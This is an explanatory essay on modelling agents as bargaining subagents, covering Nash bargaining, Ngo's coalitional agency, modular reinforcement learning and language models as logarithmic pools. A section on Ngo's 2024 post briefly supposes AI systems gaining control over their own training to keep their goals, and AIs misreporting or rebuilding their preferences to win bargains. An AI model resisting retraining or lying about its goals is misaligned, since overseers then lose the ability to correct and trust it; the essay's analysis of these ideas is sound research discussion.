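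With a separate gaming subagent for each world, the person doesn't work in the worst world, and works 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in the others as effort becomes more useful. If we also split Alice and Bob into separate subagents for each world, they bargain separately in the world without the job. Boston then beats Atlanta by 4 to 3, and the violation of independence disappears. The case for Atlanta therefore requires Bob to count California as a benefit to him even though he never got it.

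### One bargain or several

Bargaining over decisions separately can be wasteful even when chance plays no part. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny finds a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality equally plausible. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing.

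| Jenny's choices | Value to the utilitarian theory | Value to common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats the two decisions separately, she tosses a fair coin for each under Nash's rule, and each theory's expected payoff is 0. If she treats them as one decision, she follows each theory on the issue that matters more to it, and each theory's payoff is 9.

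An agent can't bargain over its whole life at once, so it has to divide its decisions into separate bargains, and the results depend on how it divides them. A weighted sum with fixed weights gives the same results however the decisions are divided, as long as the issues are independent. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum.

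### What happens without an agreement

When two countries fail to agree on a treaty, they go on without one, but it is less clear what happens when parts of one agent fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that there may be no fact about this, so the theorist has to choose a disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Their candidates include the worst that each side could get from any efficient option, a lottery to pick one side to decide everything, and doing nothing.

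For Ana's original choice, with dry and wet Saturdays equally likely and equal weights, the disagreement point changes the result completely.

| If the subagents don't agree | Exercise gets | Music gets | Nash's rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst efficient result | 0 | 0 | Hike if dry, practise if wet |
| A coin toss decides which of them chooses | 3.5 | 3 | An 85% chance of that plan and a 15% chance of always practising |
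| Ana keeps her habit of always hiking | 7 | 0 | Always hike |

In the last case, no change could benefit Music without hurting Exercise, so Ana is as stuck as a veto committee would be. Nash's rule doesn't require comparing the subagents' utilities, but the choice of disagreement point can affect the outcome as much as the choice of weights did under Harsanyi's theorem.

The zero point also has to be low enough that nobody loses. If an agreement changed the two subagents' scores by -3 and -4, the product would be 12, which is higher than the 9 from gains of 3 and 3. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* therefore excludes any agreement that leaves someone below the disagreement point, and only then multiplies. Garrabrant suggests using quantities with a natural zero, such as dollars or coconuts, but admits to having no general account of where zero points come from. The exposition notes that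 someone with a positive number of coconuts can still have lost some.

With three or more subagents, some might do better by leaving others out, so what each would get without a full agreement depends on which factions would form. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* assumes for simplicity that everyone acts alone if they can't all agree, and leaves the general case open.

Grouping members into teams can change which plan they choose, even when everyone cooperates. Suppose two teams, each of which uses Nash's rule internally, must choose a joint plan. Each team scores a plan by multiplying its members' utilities. The first plan scores 4 for each team, and the second scores 9 for one team and 2 for the other. If all the members bargained as individuals, they would multiply all their utilities together and choose the second plan, by 18 to 16. But if each team bargains as a unit, and would score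 1 without the other, the teams subtract 1 from each score before multiplying. They then choose the first plan, by 9 to 8.

Bargaining as teams is guaranteed to give the same result as bargaining as individuals only if each team would score zero on its own. A team scores zero when at least one member gains nothing from belonging to it and so has no reason to stay. This falls short of the theory Garrabrant had hoped for, in which the same rule works at every scale, however the subagents are grouped.

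## A coalition that agrees on a way of deciding

Alice and Bob could apply Nash's rule because they knew what each city was worth to the other and how likely Bob was to get the job. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks that subagents seldom know this much, because they cannot foresee most of the choices they will face or check whether the others are telling the truth about what they want. In his proposal, called coalitional agency, such subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over outcomes.

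Suppose Exercise and Music have agreed what Ana will do every Saturday for every possible forecast. If a friend then offers her a half-share in a sailing boat, their plan doesn't cover it. If they had instead agreed that Exercise decides about weekends and Music about evenings, Ana would have an answer, although neither had thought of boats. They could also agree to pick one subagent at random for each decision, vote between two options, or let one subagent choose which of the others decides.

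### Why a weighted sum rewards lying

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly. Maximising a weighted sum of reported utilities is not incentive-compatible, because a subagent can gain by exaggerating. With square-root utilities and equal weights, Exercise and Music each got half of Ana's week off. If Exercise reports double its real utility, the coalition maximises 2√x + √(1 − x), and Exercise gets 80% of the week. If Music also doubles its report, the split returns to half each, but either would then gain by reporting triple its real utility.

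*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the weighted sum to a vote in which members score every option and nobody may vote strategically. Ana has no way to enforce the ban on strategic voting.

Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1 makes doubling useless, but Exercise can still lie about the shape of its utility function. If it claims that every hour is worth as much as the first, so that its utility is x instead of √x, it gets 75% of the week. If it claims that anything less than 99% of the week is worthless, it gets 99%, because that split scores 1 + 0.1, while giving Music everything scores 1. Nash's rule also ignores scale but is open to lies about shape. Under that rule, Exercise would get two thirds of the week by claiming that every hour is worth the same.

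Ngo's example of an incentive-compatible procedure is the old way of sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. If Exercise divides the week into two parts that it likes equally, it gets half the value of the week by its own reckoning, whatever Music wants. (The method isn't perfectly proof against strategy, since a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can gain by cutting unevenly.)

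This safety can leave both subagents with less than they could have had. Suppose Ana has four free days, two dry and two wet. Exercise wants only the dry days, and Music wants only the days when its teacher is in town, which are the wet ones. Exercise doesn't know about the teacher, so it puts one dry day and one wet day in each half. Each subagent then gets only one day it wants, when each could have had two. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about buyers and sellers suggests that no procedure can always avoid losses like this.

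Ngo compares four things that a group of agents could become:

| Form of the merged agent | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy | Pareto-optimal | Gives no answer to problems nobody foresaw |
| An expected-utility maximiser | Obeys the usual axioms | Inflexible, and the theory doesn't say how to build it from its members |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and built from its members | Members can manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to reason about |
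| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, built from its members, and stable when they act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

The last two are hard to reason about because a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. You can predict an expected-utility maximiser by asking what would serve its goals if its beliefs were true, but you can't do that with a rule about weekends and evenings.

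### A market for beliefs

Ngo hopes to recover beliefs and goals from active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats the brain as a hierarchy of predictions. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that the agent acts to make it come true instead of revising it. Ngo defines a subagent as a fairly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. Depending on how strict the standard of consistency is, a subagent might range from someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, under the strictest standard, to a whole ideology under a looser one.

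When these clusters disagree, the usual method is to average their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Subagents can manipulate this too. Suppose Ana takes a simple average, Music puts the chance of rain at 20%, and Exercise believes it is 60%. Exercise can raise the average to 60% by claiming to be certain of rain.

In a prediction market, exaggeration costs money. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and Exercise thinks it is worth 60 cents. To push the price above 60 cents, Exercise would have to pay more for tickets than it thinks they are worth. A market also lets subagents specialise, and it rewards those who notice inconsistent prices. If tickets on rain cost 50 cents and tickets on dry weather cost 60, someone can sell one of each for $1.10 and pay out only $1.

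Ngo cites Critch's theorem in support. It implies that an efficient coalition whose members disagree about the facts already behaves as if they had bet their influence on their predictions. But the market gives Exercise a reason to bet honestly only if Exercise cares more about its winnings than about what Ana does with the forecast. If she hikes whenever the market favours dry weather, Exercise might buy dry-weather tickets at a loss to get her to hike.

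### An auction for actions

A trader who expects a hike can profit by predicting any part of it, such as the bus ride, but a subagent that wants the hike needs the boots, the bus and the free day together. Ngo therefore thinks one plan must control everything the agent does at a given time. If the agent picked the plan with the highest claimed value, subagents would be encouraged to exaggerate, so Ngo proposes that they bid for control.

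*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes an auction of this kind for an agent that makes a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Many programs compete to advise the agent. Each recommends an option and bids the amount of reward it promises. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. No program can bid more than its wealth.

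Suppose a program with a wealth of 2 keeps promising 0.9 and delivering 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 left. It bids all of that and gets 0.5 back, which is now the most it can bid. A program that promises 0.6 and delivers it then starts winning. All the programs also receive an allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so the agent never stops testing a program that keeps promising more than the others.

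An agent run this way can learn to handle questions too hard for it to answer. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to some binary digit of π too remote to calculate. Under standard decision theory, it should calculate the digit. This agent learns to take the digit every time, because the digits average about 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always gives at least a certain reward, and a program can easily identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that much. So nobody can exploit the agent forever, though the theorem doesn't limit how much it loses while it learns.

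Ngo expects that rational subagents would never bid more than the reward they expect. But they might bid much less. A bidder who pays its own bid does best by bidding just above its nearest rival, so a subagent that expects a reward of 0.9 may bid 0.61 if its nearest rival bids 0.6.

The bigger difficulty is that Oesterheld and colleagues' programs all compete for the same reward, while Exercise and Music want different things. If the auction rewarded each subagent in its own utility, Exercise could double its reward by doubling the utilities it reports. The subagents would first have to agree on what counts as a reward.

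### A vote on values

No observation can settle whether a hike is worth more than a day at the piano, so a prediction market can't answer the question. Ngo would have the subagents vote, using a method Newberry and Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate, then hold a random-ballot vote, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as if one ballot were drawn from a hat.

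In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira has to choose between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She gives 40% of her confidence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30% to one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. She would eat the pie if she followed her favourite theory, and the clams if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and most risk a worse result from the lottery.

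The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. Suppose Exercise has 60% of Ana's votes and Music has 40%. A hike is worth 10 to Exercise and a day at the piano is worth 6 to Music, while a short hike followed by some practice is worth 7 to Exercise and 4 to Music. Under majority rule, Exercise would choose the full hike. Under random-ballot voting, both do better if they both vote for the short hike and practice.

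| Votes | Exercise expects | Music expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes for its favourite | 6 | 2.4 |
| Both vote for the short hike | 7 | 4 |
| Only Music breaks the deal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Only Exercise breaks the deal | 8.8 | 1.6 |

But each does even better by promising to vote for the short hike and then voting for its favourite. Without deals, random-ballot voting is incentive-compatible, because a subagent's best vote is always for its favourite. That also makes any deal to vote for something else tempting to break. Ngo also concedes that the method is vulnerable to threats, since subagents can start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. For example, Music could threaten to vote for giving away Ana's hiking boots.

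A lottery can also select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord would avoid this by having the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They assume the delegates don't know about the switch, which is acceptable in a thought experiment about what a person ought to do. But Ana's subagents would notice after a few Saturdays that the option with the most votes always wins.

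Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose two theories have equal votes. Option A is worth 10 to the first and 1 to the second, B is worth 1 and 10, and C is worth 5 to each. No weights would make C the best option. But delegates who maximise expected value wouldn't choose C either, because an even lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each.

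Ngo also uses the lottery's probabilities to judge plans by how closely their results match those probabilities. If the vote gives hiking 60% and the piano 40%, a plan for the season with hiking on six of every ten Saturdays would do well, and always hiking would do badly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by a similar rule. The closeness of the match could also serve as the shared reward that the auction needs.

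Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. If so, the market's prices would be the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote would be its goals.

### Goals that protect themselves

Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* (2024) discusses what might make subagents keep their agreements. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves, which they need to do because learning can undermine a goal. For example, a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven may come to think that there are no souls and no heaven. They could drop the goal, adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive, or keep it by acting on increasingly convoluted suppositions about what would follow if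 God did exist.

The post treats the wish to replace many untidy goals with a few simple ones as another goal, which has to bargain with the rest. A simple-minded goal that secured influence early can keep it after other goals become much more intelligent. Ngo's example is childhood goals that still affect what an adult does.

Later versions of an agent will be under pressure to break commitments that earlier versions made, especially if those commitments rested on mistakes. The earlier versions may also have been too unsophisticated to predict whether anyone would keep those commitments. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent who breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. An agent that has become much more capable may also have to give up little to keep old promises. This gives an agent some reason to be loyal to its past self, but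 it does little to stop Music from breaking a deal this Saturday if nobody would find out.

The post is partly about whether advanced AI systems will come to pursue a single simple goal that is worthless to humans. Ngo suggests that their other goals might have enough bargaining power to prevent this. One objection is that training changes an AI's goals whether or not the AI agrees. Ngo replies that AIs may gain some control over their training, for example by producing the data or choosing what to explore. Outside oversight could also change the balance of power between subagents. A subagent that shared human goals could gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did.

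### Would they merge anyway?

In a discussion of Ngo's proposal, one critic repeated the argument that efficient mergers produce expected-utility maximisers, if necessary after a coin toss. Another critic applied this to Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. They could build a machine that gives all the cake to whichever of them it can supply with fewer resources. If each is equally likely to be that person, both expect slightly more cake than from an even split.

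Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails in three ways when conditions are even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob both have reasons to lie about what their cakes cost. Whoever learns that they will get no cake has a reason to leave. Outsiders can exploit the machine. Suppose cakes cost $10 and Alice and Bob have each put in $50. A friend of Alice's offers cakes at $9 on condition that Alice eats them. The machine then buys 11 cakes for Alice, using Bob's money as well as hers.

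Ngo also questions whether subagents can build an efficient merger. In a marriage where each partner makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account. Few people would trust a spouse that much, since nothing would make the one in charge keep doing so. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for the same reason.

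A third participant pointed out that machines may have better ways to build trust. One AI could let another watch as a new machine with known code replaces it, much as in Dai's plan for mergers. Ngo replied that this helps only if the code contains a readable utility function, which a neural network's doesn't. An AI could also falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rebuild itself to make the claim true. The third participant suggested basing the merger on records of how each AI was trained, and thought that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other on equal terms. Neither side had evidence about how well such checks would work.

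Incentive compatibility rules out some outcomes, although another objection is that it is an empty requirement. By the revelation principle, you can make any procedure honest by adding a machine that takes each participant's real utility and plays that participant's best strategy for them. Exercise could report its real utility, and the machine would exaggerate it in the original procedure. This shows that an honest procedure need not be a good one. But no such machine would give Exercise and Music the split that maximises the sum of their real utilities if they could do better by lying to it.

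One reader thought the coalition was unnecessary, because a single agent could choose to consult others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts. Companies have policies and internal battles that are hard to understand one contract at a time. This is a good defence of coalitions as a way to describe agents, but it doesn't show that an agent must be a coalition. Another critic pointed to simple chess programs, which search ahead and score positions by a fixed formula, without any subagents.

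Ngo answered that subagents become useful when no one can calculate every consequence. An agent with a clever, complicated plan may benefit from a part that can't follow the plan but recognises it as the kind that usually fails. If you merged that part's concepts with the rest of the agent's, you could lose that warning.

### Secrets inside one head

Most of these replies concern separate people, countries or machines. It is less clear that Exercise could deceive Music, since they share Ana's memory. Ngo agrees that subagents have access to many of the same facts and experiences. One commenter suggested that they also share some components. If Exercise and Music used the same component to represent something, Exercise could hardly hide it from Music.

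Shared memories would expose some lies. If Exercise claimed that anything less than 99% of the week was worthless, Ana could remember enjoying a single afternoon's walk. Her memories would help less with a trip she has never taken. Exercise could also make a claim true by dwelling on how miserable a day indoors feels until it really is miserable, like the AI that rebuilt itself to be angry. So there still seems to be a case for incentive-compatible procedures within one mind, though a weaker one than for two countries. Foreseeing every choice is equally hard for both.

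Nobody has proved Ngo's hypothesis, and Ngo called the work behind it vague and tentative. The closest formal result is in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025). They describe each subagent by the probability that it would produce each outcome if it acted alone, and treat the logarithm of that probability as the subagent's utility. They prove that picking one subagent at random to act can't make any of them better off than acting alone without making another worse off. By this measure, a subagent gains only if outcomes become more predictable than its own choices were, but picking at random makes outcomes less predictable than the subagents' choices were on average.

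Random-ballot voting without negotiation is much like picking a subagent at random, so the result suggests any shared gains would have to come from the bargaining beforehand. Lee and colleagues show that multiplying the subagents' probabilities together can benefit all of them when there are at least three possible outcomes. They don't model subagents who lie, break deals or choose their own procedure, the cases Ngo's hypothesis is about.

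## A learning agent with a separate learner for each goal

Ngo looked for procedures that would give subagents a reason to be honest. A programmer who builds the subagents can instead write them to report exactly what they have learned. Researchers have built agents like this since the late 1990s, mostly in the hope that several simple learners would learn faster than one complicated one, and in some tests they do. But honest subagents can still mislead the agent if they are wrong about what the agent will do next.

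### Adding up the values

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents keep a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes takes a random one to explore.

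*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent whose subagents each have their own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent sends a central arbitrator its Q-value for every action. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

An arbitrator that received only the subagents' recommendations would miss compromises. Suppose Ana again chooses between a full hike, a day at the piano, and a short hike followed by some practice. Exercise would recommend the full hike and Music the day at the piano. An arbitrator that adds the subagents' values gets 10 for the full hike, 6 for the piano, and 7 + 4 = 11 for the short hike with practice, so it picks the last option, which neither subagent would have recommended.

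Separate learners can also ignore much of the world. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to distinguish 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. A food learner that ignores the wolf has to distinguish only 625, as does a wolf learner that ignores the food.

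### Waiting forever

The best-known learning rule, Q-learning, values an action by assuming that the learner will make its own best move at every later step. This assumption is reasonable for a learner that controls the agent, but not for a subagent, because the arbitrator may choose an action that another subagent prefers.

Suppose Ana stands between a trail and a piano, each one step away. Reaching the trail is worth 1 to Exercise, reaching the piano is worth 1 to Music, and reaching either ends the day. The discount factor is 0.9.

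| Action | Exercise's value | Music's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the trail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the piano | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each subagent values waiting at 0.9 because it expects Ana to take its preferred action at the next step. They can't both be right, but the arbitrator adds their values anyway, so Ana waits. Nothing changes between steps, so she waits forever and earns nothing. Going to the trail would have been better for Exercise and no worse for Music.

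*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of trap an attractor. With two goals like these, the agent gets stuck if the discount factor times the sum of the two rewards is more than the larger reward. This happens at any discount factor above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, or above 0.75 if one reward is three times the other.

The trap resembles the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that dies between food and water because it can't choose. A coin toss would save the donkey, but it wouldn't help Ana, because she judges waiting to be better than going either way.

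The agent can also get stuck when its goals are compatible. In another of Laroche and colleagues' examples, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two squares away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With a discount factor above 0.5, the agent keeps walking into the wall, although it could collect all three fruits.

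The same thing happened in their experiments with Pac-Boy, a small version of Pac-Man in which two ghosts wander at random through a maze. They used a separate learner for each of the 75 places where a fruit might be. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but a factor that low makes the learners give little weight to distant rewards. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the learners could no longer detect distant fruit.

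### Learning from what the agent does

The Sarsa rule removes the error by basing an action's value on the move the whole agent actually makes next, whichever subagent preferred it.

Suppose Ana's subagents start with the values in the table and then switch to Sarsa, with each update completely replacing the old estimate. When Ana waits twice in a row, each subagent lowers its value for waiting from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the total falls to 1.62. Every further wait cuts the total by 10%. After six cuts it is 0.96, which is less than 1, so Ana goes to the trail or the piano.

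Russell and Zimdars proved that if every subagent uses Sarsa, the agent as a whole learns the policy that earns the most total reward. The reason is a line of algebra. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two subagents' rewards at some step, γ the discount factor, and Q₁ and Q₂ their values for the agent's next move. The subagents' new estimates add up to

(r₁ + γQ₁) + (r₂ + γQ₂) = (r₁ + r₂) + γ(Q₁ + Q₂).

The right-hand side is the estimate a single learner would make if its reward were r₁ + r₂. With Q-learning, Q₁ and Q₂ may be the values of different moves, so their sum can be higher than the total value of any single move.

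Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for learners that predict the whole agent's best move, but only if every learner sees the full situation. A food learner that doesn't see the wolf can't predict when the rabbit will run from it. Meeting this condition means losing much of the saving that made separate learners attractive. In Pac-Boy, learners that saw only their own fruit and guessed the agent's next move still played almost perfectly. They also did better than the short-sighted learners, even when the noise in their own rewards had 100 times the variance.

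A cruder fix is for each learner to assume that all later moves will be random. This creates no attractors, but it makes the agent overly cautious. The Pac-Boy agent that used it collected few of the fruits near the ghosts, because random moves there often run into a ghost.

### Four needs and one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested separate learners on an agent with several bodily needs. The agent lives on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful at a different corner, and sees only the nine squares around it. It has four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar. Each starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls by 0.004 at every step. The agent gets one life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels run down.

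One version of the agent had a single neural network, rewarded for bringing the four levels closer to their targets overall. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one level, and an arbitrator that added their values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, received the same information and used a discount factor of 0.5, which had worked best for the single-network version.

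Both agents began by moving at random and gradually reduced their random moves to 1%. This phase lasted anywhere from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer phase. The four learners did about equally well with any length, and with a phase of only one step they matched or beat the best version of the single learner. This is probably because the subagents explore for one another. When the agent goes to fetch water, the food learner also learns about places it would never have chosen to visit.

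In a second test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The single learner's other three levels moved away from their targets and didn't clearly recover, while the four learners kept theirs steady. The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports both advantages in various environments, and adds that agents with separate learners coped better as the number of needs grew. It suggests this may be why people have often described themselves as having "multiple selves".

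The result of the second test in the 2022 paper may depend heavily on the reward formula. The single learner's reward was the decrease in a quantity called drive, the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations from target. If food is 1 below its target and the other three quantities are on target, the drive is 1, and eating enough reduces it to 0. If water is also 3 below its target, the drive is √(1 + 81) ≈ 9.06, and the same meal reduces it by only about 0.06.

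Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a strength of such formulas, because in animals too, one pressing need makes satisfying another less rewarding. But a level stuck at 20 stays 15 away from its target permanently. By the formula, the same meal then removes only about 0.002, so the single learner had almost nothing to gain from looking after its other needs, while the separate learners' rewards for those needs didn't change.

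The formula also gave the two versions different goals. Under the four learners' combined reward, one level 4 below target is as bad as four levels each 2 below, but under the single learner's reward it is twice as bad. The exploration result seems more reliable because it doesn't involve a stuck level, but a fairer comparison would have given both versions the same total reward.

### Two juices

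Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, point out that the study used Q-learning with added values, the combination that Russell and Zimdars had already found to be flawed. In their own example, an agent turns left or right and then makes a second choice, and two juices count equally. These amounts fit the totals they give:

| First move | Second choice | Best average of the two juices | Average the learners report |
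|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 of juice 1, or 3 of juice 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Right | 1 of juice 1, or 9 of juice 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

One learner predicts that the agent will get 7 after a left turn, and the other predicts 3, but the agent can get only one of these. The agent therefore turns left half the time.

An experiment by Laroche and colleagues suggests how a flawed rule could beat a sound one in the study of four needs. They trained networks to estimate the value of positions in a fruit-collecting game from 1,000 examples. In theory, an agent that knows the true values collects the fruit much faster than one that adds up a separate value for each fruit. But the true values were much harder to learn, and with so few examples the networks trained on the simpler sums did better. The low discount factor probably helped Dulberg and colleagues' agent too, because it shrinks the part of each estimate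 that depends on later moves, which is where the error is. With a discount factor of 0.5, Ana's wait at the front door would score the same as going to the trail.

Switching to Sarsa would create a different problem for an animal, because its needs change. Suppose an agent has wanted only juice 2 for a while. It walks past juice 1 every time, so with Sarsa, the learner for juice 1 gradually unlearns that the path leads there. When the agent wants juice 1 again, it has to relearn the route. This undermines one advantage of keeping values separate, which is that the agent can change its behaviour as soon as its needs change. For example, the agent in *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals learn about several kinds of reward, does this by weighting separately learned values by its current needs.

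Mahajan and Seymour propose soft Q-learning, which penalizes each learner for departing from a default behavior. The learners then no longer assume perfect play in the future, and their values stayed stable in simulations where priorities kept shifting. Combining the values with a soft maximum instead of a sum is provably optimal if the total reward is also a soft maximum of the separate rewards. With equal weights and a typical setting, that total is about 3.3 for rewards of 4 and 0 but 2 for rewards of 2 and 2, while an ordinary average is 2 for both pairs. The method is therefore exact for an agent that would rather satisfy one need well than two needs moderately. They also simulated an ordinary sum of rewards in the same framework, and it too did better than adding up Q-values.

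Engineers mostly use a single learner for all the goals. According to Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, programs that learn to balance several objectives now commonly use one simple network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. The researchers set out to improve this network's design, including by keeping its internal numbers in a stable range. A single learner with these improvements would be harder for four separate learners to outperform than the plain network of 2022. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that developers of language models typically use an even simpler method, combining objectives such as helpfulness and accuracy in a fixed weighted sum.

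### One total reward

Separate learners can help an agent learn without giving the finished agent conflicting goals. If Ana's two subagents learn perfectly with Sarsa, she behaves like an agent with one learner whose reward is the sum of theirs. The designer set this overall goal by choosing to add the subagents' values. You could replace both subagents with a single network trained to copy her choices, and her behavior would look the same.

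The scale of each learner's rewards then acts as its weight. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, the rabbit's score fell because that learner now had too much influence over the rabbit's actions. They cite a 2006 proof, based on Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, that no arbitrator choosing among three or more actions can ignore these scales and also meet four other reasonable conditions. One of those conditions is that no subagent always gets its way.

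The proposed solution gives the arbitrator its own reward of 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step that brings no food but avoids the wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. The arbitrator learns which subagent to put in charge in each situation, and multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten no longer does any harm. But the arbitrator's reward is again a single utility function, which the designer has written down explicitly.

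Competing needs are therefore weak evidence of competing subagents. Yoshida and colleagues' model has one drive and one reward, yet thirst makes food less attractive to it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives conditions under which any agent that does well on average across certain families of tasks must have modules and keep track of internal drives. This doesn't show that such an agent contains subagents, because a variable can track hunger without belonging to a subagent that wants food.

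The separate values can still help people understand the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use such values to explain why an agent preferred one action to another. Ana's values would show that she chose the short hike over the full one because it gained 4 points for Music and lost only 3 for Exercise.

Endless waiting would be better evidence of separate learners than competing needs are. If Ana spent every Saturday on the sofa because Exercise and Music each expected to get its way in an hour, no positive weights on their goals would explain her behaviour. Even so, two bad forecasts would be causing the waiting. Once both subagents learned what she actually does on Saturdays, she would get up, although they would still want different things.

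## A language model treated as a pool of subagents

Programmers built the food and water learners as separate subagents and decided how to add up their values. Nobody builds subagents into a language model, but Lee and colleagues treat one as a coalition in a theory they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The subagents are probability distributions over outcomes, such as the next word of a reply, and the whole model is their weighted geometric average, which statisticians call a logarithmic pool.

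### Adding scores and multiplying probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer gives every possible token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model is writing as Ana, the next word is either "hike" or "practise", and each word's score is the average of the scores from two subagents, Exercise and Company. Exercise alone would choose "hike" 80% of the time, so it scores "hike" higher than "practise" by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. Company, which wants Ana to see her friends, would choose "hike" 60% of the time, so it scores "hike" higher by 0.41. The average difference is 0.90, which softmax converts to a 71% chance of "hike".

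Adding scores before softmax has the same effect as multiplying probabilities after it. If the weights add up to one, the pool chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to

P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two subagents give it. Most modern networks end in a softmax, so whenever you can write a network's final scores as a sum of contributions, you can also describe its output as a logarithmic pool.

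A linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, which gives "hike" a 70% chance. This is the same as picking a subagent at random and letting it act. The two kinds of pool differ most when one subagent rules something out, because logarithmic pooling gives every subagent a veto. If Exercise gave "practise" no chance, the logarithmic pool would never choose it, while the linear pool would still choose it 20% of the time.

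### Who gains by joining

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for measuring a subagent's welfare by the logarithm of its probabilities. Active inference treats goals as predictions, and developers train language models to maximise the logarithm of the probability the models assign to real text.

The welfare gap is a subagent's average welfare when the pool chooses, minus its average welfare when the subagent chooses alone. Exercise gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 from a hike and ln 0.2 = −1.61 from practice. Its average welfare is −0.50 when it chooses alone and about −0.62 when the pool chooses, so Exercise loses about 0.12 by joining, while Company gains about 0.04.

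With only two outcomes, no pool of two subagents can benefit one without hurting the other. A subagent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the subagent does, and the pool's probability for each outcome always lies between those of the two subagents. The more confident subagent therefore loses if they have the same favourite, and both lose if their favourites differ.

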